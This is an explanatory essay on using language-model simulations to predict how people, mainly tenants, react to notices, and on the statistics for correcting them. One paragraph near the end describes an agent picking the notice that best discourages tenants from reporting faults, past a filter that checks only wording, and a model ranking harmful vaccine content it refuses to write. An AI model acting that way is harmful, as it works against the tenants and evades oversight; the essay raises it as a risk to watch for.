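Twins that predict individuals well can also miss the treatment effect. Suppose a set of twins correctly predicts how each of 2,000 tenants will respond to Notice A, but its predictions don't change with the wording. If Notice C would persuade 80 more tenants to register, the predictions for Notice C are still right for 1,920 tenants, or 96%, but they show no difference between the two notices.

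Only the five experiments in the Stanford study test this kind of change. Four of them worked on both the human participants and the twins, and the fifth worked on neither. The effect sizes for the two groups have a correlation of 0.98, but this depends heavily on one experiment with an effect of 9.45, on a scale where most effects are below 1. Leaving that experiment out lowers the correlation to about 0.75, based on only four experiments. In the other three that worked, the twins' effects were between three and nine times too large. An agent that took such figures literally would greatly overestimate how much a small change of wording would affect the tenants' behaviour.

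All five experiments had also appeared in journals between 2015 and 2017, so the results may have been in the model's training data. Luke Hewitt, another Stanford researcher, told Miller that GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments published after its training just as accurately as those of older ones. That work has since appeared in *Nature*, and it is better evidence than anything in the twin study that a model can predict results it wasn't trained on.

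### Why known faults need not rule out simulation

Anthis and colleagues accept that current simulations have five faults. The answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, and lean too far towards what would please the user. The fourth fault is *alienness*, which means that a model reaches a humanlike answer by a process unlike a human's, so the match may break down under closer inspection. In personality tests, for example, models reproduce the broad patterns but do worse on individual items. The fifth is poor *generalisation*, which means that a model does well on famous surveys of well-studied populations and badly elsewhere.

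They argue that researchers can work on all five, and that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. A model that is too agreeable when playing a customer may do better if asked to predict the customer's response as an expert would. Detailed interviews can replace personas that invite stereotypes. Some results support this view, including the narrower gap between political groups in the Stanford study.

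The remedies for alienness and poor generalisation are much vaguer, and partly consist of testing again as the science advances. Anthis told Miller that solving these two problems may require a general theory of how language models work, which nobody has. A reaction check depends most on generalisation.

Progress has also been uneven. In July 2025, Anthis thought that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Using interviews, the much newer model matched 69.4% of answers on the Stanford survey, compared with 68.85% for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the human consistency figures differ slightly between the versions. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion surveys, asked whether AI can stand in for survey-takers and answered "not really."

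Anthis and colleagues already recommend simulation for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Looking for ways tenants could misread a notice fits that description well, but letting an agent pick the winning notice and send it does not, because there is no later human study in which researchers could find the mistake.

### When the alternative is no forecast

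The practical argument for simulation is that it costs less and takes less time than asking people. Park and colleagues paid each participant at least $90, or about $95,000 in total. Argyle and colleagues ran one of their three GPT-3 studies for $29, and Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes. If an agent sends 5,000 messages a day, paying 20 people $1 each to read every message first would cost $100,000 a day, and most of the replies would come too late. Without simulation, such an agent would often have no forecast of how people will react.

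Even if a simulation costs little to run, it is useful only if it chooses better than chance. If the agent has two drafts of each message and the simulation picks the better one 55% of the time, the agent makes 250 more good choices a day than it would at random. At 41%, GPT-4's accuracy with the dating profiles, it would make 450 fewer. To find out whether the simulation helps, someone has to compare some of its forecasts with what people actually did.

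The argument is also weaker for rare and important actions. The housing association has only one notice to send, so it could show the three drafts to 30 tenants in an afternoon, including some who have never been online.

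## The case that simulated reactions are not evidence about people

Dokyun Lee, who teaches information systems at Boston University, would probably tell the association to skip the simulation and go straight to those 30 tenants. In *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (2026), Lee compares studying people through a language model to interviewing a parrot about its owner's mental health. The parrot may get things right, but you can only find out by asking the owner, which makes interviewing the parrot unnecessary.

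Sceptics like Lee mostly doubt that simulated reactions are accurate, or that anyone can know when they are. Some also object that simulating people is no substitute for consulting them, an objection that would apply even if the simulation were perfectly accurate.

### Why fitting past behaviour may not be enough

Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* explains one of Lee's main arguments. A language model is a *function approximator*, a system that can fit almost any pattern linking inputs to outputs. Lee argues that it captures the patterns in human behaviour but not the principles that produce them, so it has no basis for predicting what people will do in a new situation. Physics does have such principles, which is why the same laws of motion work for a kicked ball and a rocket.

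Suppose the association has raised monthly rents by £10, £20 and £30 in different years, and received 20, 40 and 60 complaints. For a rise of £25, 50 complaints is a reasonable forecast, because £25 lies between known cases. Extending the same pattern to a rise of £150 gives 300 complaints, but tenants who can't pay that much may move out or organise a rent strike, which the association couldn't predict from the earlier figures. Stafford adds that people adapt and differ from one another, which makes past behaviour a poorer guide to new circumstances. He thinks this limits all of psychology, with or without language models.

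In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao, Lee, Burtch and colleagues tested how models handle an unfamiliar task, using a little-known game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which earns you 39. If you expect the other player to have worked that out, your best request is 18, and so on.

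In the shekel game, people typically ask for 17 shekels. In early 2024, Gao and colleagues gave the game to eight models, 1,000 times each. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and no model's spread of answers matched that of the 108 people in the original experiment. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest, a famous game that tests the same skill. But the models could recite the rules of the beauty contest 75% to 100% of the time and the rules of the shekel game almost never, so Gao and colleagues suspect that the earlier successes came partly from memory. When they trained GPT-4o on the human answers, its choices became statistically indistinguishable from people's, but Lee reports that it still failed on a simple variation of the game.

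Some of these early models got the rules wrong and responded as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Newer models are less likely to make that mistake, but a model that gets the rules right may still play differently from people.

A better reply to Lee is that some predictions have held up in new cases, including GPT-4's predictions for experiments published after its training. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, went further by designing 883,320 new games for which no human data existed. They drew 1,500 at random and registered their test plan in advance. Their simulated players had instructions based on theories of behaviour, together with human data from a few related games. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than either standard game theory or a model that assumes people differ in how many steps ahead they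 reason.

This is hard to reconcile with Stafford's conclusion that the models are useless in any new situation. But the same study found that language models predicted less well without the special instructions and data, and an agent that gives a model only a short tenant persona is closer to that setup. Games also have fixed rules and payoffs, unlike a letter about repairs. Horton advises Anthropic, which sells language models.

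Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Nobody has sent Notice A before, but many organisations have moved services online, and people have written a great deal about it. Forecasting the tenants' first reaction is probably more like forecasting the £25 rent rise than the £150 one.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about the people who use the results. An *illusion of understanding* is a false belief about how well you understand something. They describe several that AI tools could encourage in scientists, and the housing association could fall for the same ones:

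- The *illusion of explanatory depth* is believing that you can explain something better than you really can. Housing officers might read 200 fluent replies from simulated tenants and think they know why people put off registering.
- The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that you have considered every possibility, when you have considered only those the tool can test. The simulation compares wordings, so nobody asks whether the website works on an old phone.
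- The *illusion of objectivity* is believing that a tool has no viewpoint, or can represent everybody's. The personas cover every age and income, but one model wrote all the answers.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations, and students who answered test questions with AI help, overestimated their own knowledge. Those experiments didn't involve simulated respondents, so applying the results here takes some guesswork. People could become overconfident even if the models are good, and Messeri and Crockett think the risk may grow as AI tools become more convincingly human, because people will trust them more readily. They don't oppose all use of AI in research.

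In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) question whether researchers can even interpret a simulated answer. They imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, and the click is recorded as a preference for one website design over another. If a person had clicked, the researcher could imagine being in their place and infer that they liked the design. She can't infer this from the alien's click, and she has only weak grounds for inferring a preference from a language model's answer.

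An agent may not need that kind of understanding. Barometer readings help predict rain because people have compared them with the weather many times. Similarly, an agent with a good record of picking the better notice could keep picking notices without knowing why they work.

But a good record of predictions would not show that the simulated tenants' reasons are right. Messeri and Crockett call assuming otherwise the *prediction–explanation fallacy*, and it matters when an agent uses those reasons to rewrite a notice. In the shekel game, GPT-4's stated reason for requesting 19 was to avoid losses. In another version, every request below 20 costs the same three shekels, so requesting 17 is no riskier than requesting 19. GPT-4's choices didn't change, so its explanation was probably wrong. People misreport their reasons too, and simulated reasons can still help the agent spot ambiguous wording.

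### Checking forecasts where no human data exist

Lee objects that testing a simulation against existing human answers shows nothing about the cases where people most want to use one. Even if a model correctly predicts how someone handles one task, nobody can say whether it will be right about a slightly different one, because there is no reliable way to measure how different two tasks are. Lee also sees little point in collecting human answers to calibrate a model: "If we have human data, we have the data."

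Manning and Horton's test suggests a way around the first problem. They defined a large set of games and tested a random sample, so the average result should hold for the rest of the set, even though they didn't measure how far each new game was from the old ones.

An agent with plenty of similar messages to send can do the same. Suppose it sends 5,000 payment reminders a day. It picks 200 at random, records whether it expects each customer to pay within a week, and later checks who did. If 140 forecasts are right, its accuracy for all such reminders is probably between 64% and 76%. This also answers the remark about already having the data, because the agent can use what it observed about 200 customers to learn something about the other 4,800. To learn whether it can choose the better of two reminders, it would also have to send each one to a random group of customers.

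But a sample of payment reminders can't show how well the agent would predict reactions to an office closure, and the housing association has no similar notices to sample. Lee's objection therefore applies much more strongly to one-off decisions than to routine messages. He accepts some routine use in narrow settings with plenty of data and regular checks against people.

The human data also come disproportionately from people who are easy to study. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that simulated participants entrench psychology's reliance on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and on tasks removed from everyday life. A simulation could pass every available test and still be wrong about a 71-year-old tenant who has never been online. A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance,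 Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this criticism "correct but incomplete" because language models can also make it easier to study a wider range of people. For example, the association could use a language model to translate its questions, then put them to tenants who speak little English.

### Simulating people without consulting them

Even if a simulation perfectly predicted every tenant's reaction to Notice A, the tenants would still have had no say in whether the association should move repair bookings online.

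Agnew and colleagues object to replacing human participants in research and technology development with simulated ones because they think participation should represent people's interests and give them some power over the result. Human participants can withhold information, opt out, complain and resist. A simulated tenant can produce a complaint, but it can't refuse to take part, go to a newspaper or turn up at the next board meeting.

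Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, adds that simulated respondents have no local knowledge and no real stake in the issue. The lack of local knowledge is partly a problem of accuracy, which someone can reduce by adding facts to the prompt, such as that the library where many tenants use the internet has just closed. No prompt can give the simulation a stake, though, because it has nothing to lose if repairs stop.

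Agnew and colleagues separate this moral objection from practical faults that better models might overcome, such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority opinions. The objection therefore doesn't depend on how accurate the simulations are.

Greater accuracy can even make things worse for the person being simulated. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Automatons* that highly faithful simulations raise their own legal and ethical concerns, particularly when the people they imitate have little control over them. They distinguish five degrees of control, which the table applies to a tenant and her digital twin.

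| Degree of control | What it could mean for the tenant |
|---|---|
| None | The association builds the twin from her repair records without telling her |
| Consulted | It asks for her views once, before building the twin |
| Included | She can give feedback at every stage, but the association decides |
| In control | She makes some of the decisions, such as which records it may use |
| Ownership | She decides everything, including whether the twin exists |

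Agreeing to one use doesn't mean agreeing to all of them. A tenant might be happy for the association to test notices on her twin, but not to use the twin to find the lowest compensation she would accept for a flooded kitchen.

The objection has less force where a simulation doesn't replace any consultation. Nobody normally consults a customer before emailing him, and trying to predict how he will take the email is ordinary consideration. Simulation can also spare people distress, for instance when an association wants to compare wordings of an eviction letter. Real involvement in a process doesn't always give people power over it either, as Agnew and colleagues acknowledge. The 30 tenants who read the drafts may improve the wording without influencing the policy.

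If simulations stand in for people, Agnew and colleagues want those people to help set the agenda, supervise the simulations and be able to object. A tenants' panel could do this for the association by debating the move to online booking, reviewing the personas and reading the worst replies. Without such involvement, the association could still fairly use a simulation to make its notice clearer, but it should not tell its board that it has consulted the tenants.

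### When the model changes

A simulation that has passed its tests can become unreliable when the model behind it changes. Bickley warns that providers can change or retire models without notice, which makes earlier findings hard to repeat. When Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment at different times, they found small but statistically significant differences in the answers. They warn that a general model name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" can refer to different versions at different times, and advise researchers to record the exact version.

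Developers can avoid unannounced changes by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one. They can also run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no provider can withdraw it. But people's attitudes change while the model stays the same, a problem Agnew and colleagues call *value lock-in*. In their example, a model trained on data from before 2018 would not predict how social media users' worries about privacy shifted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March of that year.

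Developers therefore need to repeat their tests whenever they change the model, and to collect new human responses from time to time even when the model stays the same. The agent that sends payment reminders could test a new version of the model on its 200 recorded cases. This test would probably detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 55%, but could easily miss a fall to 68%. An association that sends one or two important notices a year would have far too few cases to detect either drop.

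## The case for correcting simulations with human data

Supporters of the middle view expect a simulation to be wrong but think it is still useful if the error is known. They measure the error on a small number of real people and correct for it, as you would subtract two kilos from the reading on a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy.

### Close enough, or corrected

Hullman and colleagues call the usual way of justifying a simulation *heuristic validation*. Researchers show that a model matched people in one setting, then use its answers uncorrected in a similar setting where they have no human data. In *statistical calibration*, researchers instead collect some human answers to the question they are studying and use them to correct the simulated ones.

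Small errors can badly distort conclusions if they follow a pattern. Suppose 80% of younger tenants and 40% of older tenants register for online repairs, and the groups are the same size. A simulation that predicts 70% and 50% gets the overall figure of 60% right but halves the gap between the groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time.

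Hullman and colleagues also set out two conditions that must hold for simulated answers to safely replace human ones. The model must not have seen the test cases in training, and its errors must not bias the researcher's estimate. Nobody can confirm the second condition without human data.

### The prediction-powered estimate

The standard correction is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a statement that is true of any simulation, good or bad:

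true average = simulated average + average gap between real and simulated answers

The association can compute the simulated average for all 2,000 tenants. It can't compute the gap for all of them, but it can estimate the gap from a random sample. Suppose it asks 50 tenants whether they accept the change described in the notice:

- Simulated acceptance, all 2,000 tenants: 80%
- Simulated acceptance, the 50 tenants asked: 78%
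- Real acceptance, the same 50 tenants: 62%
- Corrected estimate: 80% + (62% − 78%) = 64%

The simulation's estimate was 16 points too high for the tenants in the sample, so the association subtracts 16 points from the total. The method doesn't require the simulation to be accurate. If the estimate had been ten points higher for everyone, the correction would have been ten points larger and the answer would still be 64%.

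The sample has to be random. If the association emails the 50 tenants, it will miss those who are not online, and if the simulation misjudges those tenants most, the correction will be too small.

### How much the simulation adds

A sample of 50 leaves a lot of uncertainty. Here is one way the answers could have come out:

| | Tenant accepts | Tenant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted acceptance | 28 | 11 |
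| Simulation predicted refusal | 3 | 8 |

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, each error is the real answer minus the simulated one. The errors have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error of the corrected figure is 0.5 / √50, or about 7 percentage points. The true acceptance rate could easily be from 50% to 78%.

If the association ignores the simulation and uses only the 50 real answers, its estimate is 62%, with a standard error of 6.9 points. The corrected estimate is therefore no more precise than this one, even though the simulation was right about 36 of the 50 tenants. Simulated answers improve precision here only if their errors vary less than the real answers do, and in this example the errors vary slightly more.

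Statisticians have a remedy, which is to give the simulation less weight. The formula can be rearranged to start from the human answers:

estimate = 62% + λ × (80% − 78%)

The term in brackets is the simulation's contribution. The simulation predicts slightly less acceptance among the 50 tenants sampled than among tenants in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many reluctant people. The weight λ sets how much the association adjusts for this. At 0 it makes no adjustment, and at 1 it gets the earlier estimate of 64%. For these answers the best weight is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 62.9% with a standard error of 6.4 points. That is as precise as surveying about 58 tenants without a simulation.

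Gains in real studies have been similar. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human ones. This may be partly because people often answer the same question differently on different days, which makes them hard to predict by any method.

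A more accurate simulation would help much more. If the standard deviation of its errors fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the 50 tenants would give about as precise an estimate as 130 would without the simulation.

### Where the 24–86% figure comes from

Supporters of correction often point to how inaccurate uncorrected simulations can be. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, cites a finding that they are biased by 24% to 86%. The range comes from the abstract of *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), and the 24% figure doesn't describe language models.

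Krsteski and colleagues simulated answers to three questions from American surveys, about what people had eaten, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They measured the error in each estimated average as a percentage of the true average. The 24% error came from a baseline that used people's earlier answers for the diet question and random answers for the other two. The four methods that used language models had average errors of 35% to 86%.

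The errors behind those averages varied widely between questions. One method was off by 181% on diet and 33% on the Supreme Court. On living standards, random answers came within 2.3% of the true average, while the language models missed it by 34% to 50%. The study used GPT-4o mini and three open models of a similar class, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. It is good evidence that uncorrected simulations can fail badly, but 24–86% is not a general error rate.

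With 100 human answers per question, correction at full weight reduced the average error to between 7% and 19%, but the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone. Tuning the weight reduced errors to between 3% and 5% and improved precision by as much as surveying 1% to 7% more people would, on average. The largest single gain was equivalent to 14% more people, on the diet question. The tuned weights averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers. A random sample of 100 people would be unbiased without any simulation, so the language model added only the small gain in precision.

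Krsteski and colleagues also found that applying one correction to everybody can make the estimate worse for some groups. On the diet question, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. This matters for the housing association because a random sample of 50 would include only about four of its 160 tenants without internet access. Those tenants may be much less willing than the simulation predicts, and taking 16 points off everybody's acceptance rate would hide that. The association could survey 30 of them and correct their figure separately.

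Correction also changes only the number. The simulated tenants' replies stay as cheerful as before, so correction doesn't help an agent that reads them to work out how to rewrite the notice.

### Correcting the difference between two notices

To choose between notices, the association has to correct the predicted difference between them, and measuring the error on one notice isn't enough to do that. In the earlier example, Simulation 2's prediction for Notice A was two points too high and put it ahead of Notice C, which is actually four points better. Subtracting two points from both predictions corrects the one for Notice A but still leaves Notice A ahead.

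The association therefore needs an experiment that randomly assigns tenants to Notice A or Notice C. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out how to add simulated answers to such experiments. They assume that researchers have predictions for everyone in the experiment but real responses from only some of them. They derive a family of estimators that are unbiased for the treatment effect even in small samples, and compare when each one improves precision. Some estimators tune the weight given to predictions separately for each version of the treatment, which makes sense because a model may predict reactions to one notice better than to another. Their software, *mixedsubjects* (2026), also helps researchers decide how to split a budget between human answers and predictions.

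These methods can't make up for a very small sample. With 25 tenants per notice, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, while the true difference is four. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 2,350 tenants. Even if adding simulated answers helped as much as having 14% more tenants, the association would still need about 2,060, which is more than it has. It could find out whether one notice is disastrous, but not which of two decent notices is slightly better.

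CALM, a method from Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, makes use of what participants have written. Trial analysts already adjust for facts such as age and sex, but usually leave out free text. CALM works in three steps:

1. A language model reads everything known about each participant, including free text, and predicts how they would respond to each version of the treatment.
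2. The analyst removes the part of each prediction that age, sex and similar facts already explain. What remains averages zero, so it can't push the result up or down.
3. The analyst gives the remainder more weight in groups where predictions track real outcomes closely, and little or none where they don't.

The benefit depends on the square of the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. If half the participants get a treatment and the correlation is 0.4, CALM removes 8% (0.5 × 0.4²) of the variance that remains in the average response to that treatment after accounting for the other facts. Useless predictions do no harm in large samples, though the proofs don't cover very small ones.

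Ruan and colleagues tested CALM on data modelled on a trial of smartphone therapy for depression, in which participants had written about why they enrolled. CALM gave more precise estimates than standard methods. Giving the model a few participants' real outcomes as examples often improves its predictions, but in the tests, treating those predictions as ordinary background facts biased the results, and more examples made the bias worse. CALM avoids this bias by keeping the examples separate from the participants it analyses and averaging over many random sets of examples.

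On the real trial data, CALM found a significant effect among Hispanic women that standard methods did not find. Ruan and colleagues count this as a discovery, but nobody knows the true effect in that group, and searching through subgroups can produce an effect by chance.

### Rules for when a simulation is enough

Some researchers would also restrict what people use simulations for. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to replace focus groups with simulated ones. The rules depend on the purpose of the group, the harm a wrong answer could do, and how well the simulation is grounded in data about real voters.

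Whether a simulation is suitable depends first on its purpose. Novelli and colleagues would always require real people if a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking to one another. If the party wants to compare messages, a simulation can help, but it needs better data as the stakes rise. For the most serious decisions, the party may use the simulation to decide what to test, but must then test it on people. In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli said that internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, whereas deciding whether to join an alliance carries far too much.

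Under these rules, the association could use simulated tenants to cut ten drafts to three, but it would have to show those three to real tenants, because it can't take the notice back and a bad one could stop people reporting faults. It couldn't use the simulation to find out why tenants distrust the website. The rules are the researchers' judgement, and a party or housing association would still have to decide what counts as high risk.

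Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. An agent could do this without any bad intent, by rewording its prompt until a notice passes the simulation. Recording every run would expose the problem, and collecting the human answers after the agent has settled on a draft would stop it from tuning the draft to fit them.

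### Actions with no human sample

All these corrections need human responses to the planned action, or at least to a description of it. For a one-time action, the association has three imperfect substitutes for those responses.

The agent can ask tenants what they would do, as in the worked example. The correction then removes the difference between simulated and real *answers*, but not the difference between what tenants say and what they do. If 62% say they accept the change but only 45% register, the corrected forecast of 64% is close to the share who say they accept but 19 points above the share who register.

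The association could instead send the notice to 100 random tenants a few weeks early and count how many register. This measures behaviour and is the best option where it is possible. But those tenants may tell their neighbours, who would then no longer be reacting to the notice alone. Some actions, such as announcing a merger, also cannot be tried on a small group first.

The remaining substitute is human data from an earlier case. Suppose the simulation was 16 points too optimistic about last year's change to rubbish collection. Subtracting 16 points from the repairs forecast assumes that the error will be the same again, so it is still heuristic validation. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that can adjust for a sample with the wrong mix of people, such as too many young tenants, but those methods don't help when the right people answered a different question.

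Even these substitutes are mostly unavailable for the repair contractor. He is a single person, and asking him what he would accept starts the negotiation the agent wanted to rehearse. The agent could study how other contractors responded to similar offers, but it would have to judge for itself whether he is like them.

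## Can models predict which message or intervention will work?

When an agent can't try an action on people first, it has to rely on its model's estimate of which draft will do better. In a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

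### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. The 70 experiments in the *Nature* study used nationally representative samples of Americans and had plans registered in advance. Together they measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the prompts included the design of the experiment, the answer scales, and a profile of a fictional participant, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers then estimated each effect by comparing the simulated answers in different conditions.

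GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, so when it predicted a large effect, the real one was usually large too. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect) on a slightly different set of effects.

The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. Well-known open-weight models also did well.

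Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. The housing association could therefore ask a few housing officers to predict the effect of each notice before they see the simulation, then average their forecasts with the model's. Bickley also reports that accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

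Older models may be a poor guide to what newer ones can do. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecasts by 119 human experts correlated at 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

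### When the predicted effect is twice the real one

Suppose a simulation predicts that 60% of tenants will register after Notice A, 62% after Notice B and 68% after Notice C. Notice C promises help by phone, so the association would have to hire a temporary worker to provide it. The association decides that hiring someone is worth the money only if Notice C brings in at least 100 more registrations than Notice A, a difference of 5 percentage points.

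| | Predicted gain over A | Gain after halving | Extra registrations after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice B | 2 points | 1 point | 20 |
| Notice C | 8 points | 4 points | 80 |

Halving the gains doesn't change the ranking, and C still brings in the most registrations. But its gain is now below the 5-point threshold, so the association shouldn't hire the worker to increase registrations. If the agent had used the 8 points without halving them, it would have predicted 160 extra registrations and recommended hiring.

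Human forecasters also overestimated the effects in the *Nature* study, according to taz, so asking the housing officers wouldn't correct the overestimate. If the officers predict a gain of 6 points and the simulation predicts 8, the average of 7 is probably still too high.

The ranking is reliable only if every prediction is too high by about the same factor. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 8 points for C, which is five times too large, and correctly predicts a gain of 2 points for B. C's true gain is then 1.6 points, so B is better even though the model ranked C first. Inflation does vary this much. In the Stanford study of digital twins, it ranged from threefold to ninefold across three experiments.

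Sometimes the predicted effects are too small. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* uses data from thousands of A/B tests that showed different news headlines to different users and measured how often they clicked. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click each headline, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. At that rate, a true gain of 4 points would appear as about 1.6 points, and halving the predicted gain would make the error worse.

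Unlike the *Nature* study, the headline test measured real clicks, used a smaller model, and had the model estimate a rate instead of simulating a sample of people. Any of these differences could explain why the error went the other way. The association therefore can't assume that a correction factor of two from survey experiments will work for registrations. It would need a factor from notices like its own.

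### Choosing between similar drafts

A high correlation across 469 effects doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 can choose between three notices about the same website. The experiments covered different topics, and a model can score well overall by recognising that some kinds of intervention work much better than others. An agent usually has to compare drafts that are much more alike.

Megastudies are closer to this problem because each one tests many interventions. Ashokkumar and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, about 40 per study on average. Its predictions correlated with the results less strongly than for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. taz describes the megastudies as involving field experiments, so the drop may be due to real-world settings as well as closer comparisons. Since GPT-4 did about as well as the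 experts, it could still be useful to an association with no experts to ask.

Choosing different messages for different people is even harder. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of *main effects*, which are average differences between conditions, but only 46% to 63% of *interactions*, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. To decide who should get which notice, an agent needs to predict interactions, such as Notice C gaining 10 points among tenants over 65 and nothing among younger ones. The simulated effects were again consistently too large. A replication rate also doesn't show how often a model finds an effect where people show none.

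*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tests predictions of experiments in real settings, where participants are more varied and treatments more complicated. An automated system extracts the details of each published experiment and prompts a model to choose the outcome. Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues (2026), in *The AI interviewer*, report its accuracy as about 78% over 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports the same accuracy for 319 experiments and says accuracy was lower for studies about gender or outside the West. The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess, such as always predicting that the intervention works, would be right.

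A model that can rank helpful messages can also rank harmful ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists about the likely uses and risks of such predictions. They also tested some of the risks, including whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such content yet still help someone find the most effective example in an existing set. An agent told to cut repair costs could similarly choose the notice that best discourages tenants from reporting faults, even if every sentence in it looks harmless. A filter that only checks the wording would miss this, so someone also has to check what the agent is optimising for.

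### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji tested whether simulations that give realistic answers also give accurate treatment effects. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, in which each participant received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, and another asked them to write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by how many trees (zero to eight) participants got planted by doing a task.

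GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated every participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared these models with two kinds of regression, which are statistical formulas fitted to human answers. All outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average error, in points | Language models | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

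The language models were only about 7% worse than regression at predicting individual answers, but their error on treatment effects was 2.1 times as large. Regression had the advantage of learning from human answers, which an agent wouldn't have for a new action. The comparison still matters, because anyone who checked only the individual answers would have thought the two methods were almost equally good.

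Li and Ji then chose prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as an agent's developer might have to. The prompt that did best for all three models included answers from six similar people. When Li and Ji used it to predict treatment effects, the error grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

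Another prompt told the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of duty before predicting an answer. It didn't consistently improve predictions of individual answers, but it reduced the error in predicted treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations. A developer who chose prompts by realism would probably have rejected it.

The realism of the answers was no better a guide to where the predictions would work. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the predicted effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were in both the top ten for realistic answers and the top ten for accurate effects. In two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people altogether, more realistic answers again did not consistently come with more accurate predictions.

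Li and Ji measure accuracy differently from the *Nature* study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If three notices have true effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 4 points. Li and Ji also tested only small models and climate interventions, so stronger models or other topics might give better results.

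### Why actions are harder to predict than opinions

The errors in the climate study were largest for predictions of action. Among human participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers it was 0.39, and the prompt that asked for reasoning about values raised it to 0.75. The model seems to predict people's actions partly from their opinions.

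This could easily mislead the association. Suppose Notice B convinces another 200 tenants that online booking is a good idea, but only 30 of them register, because the others forget or get stuck on the password page. A model that assumes people act on their opinions might predict 150 registrations.

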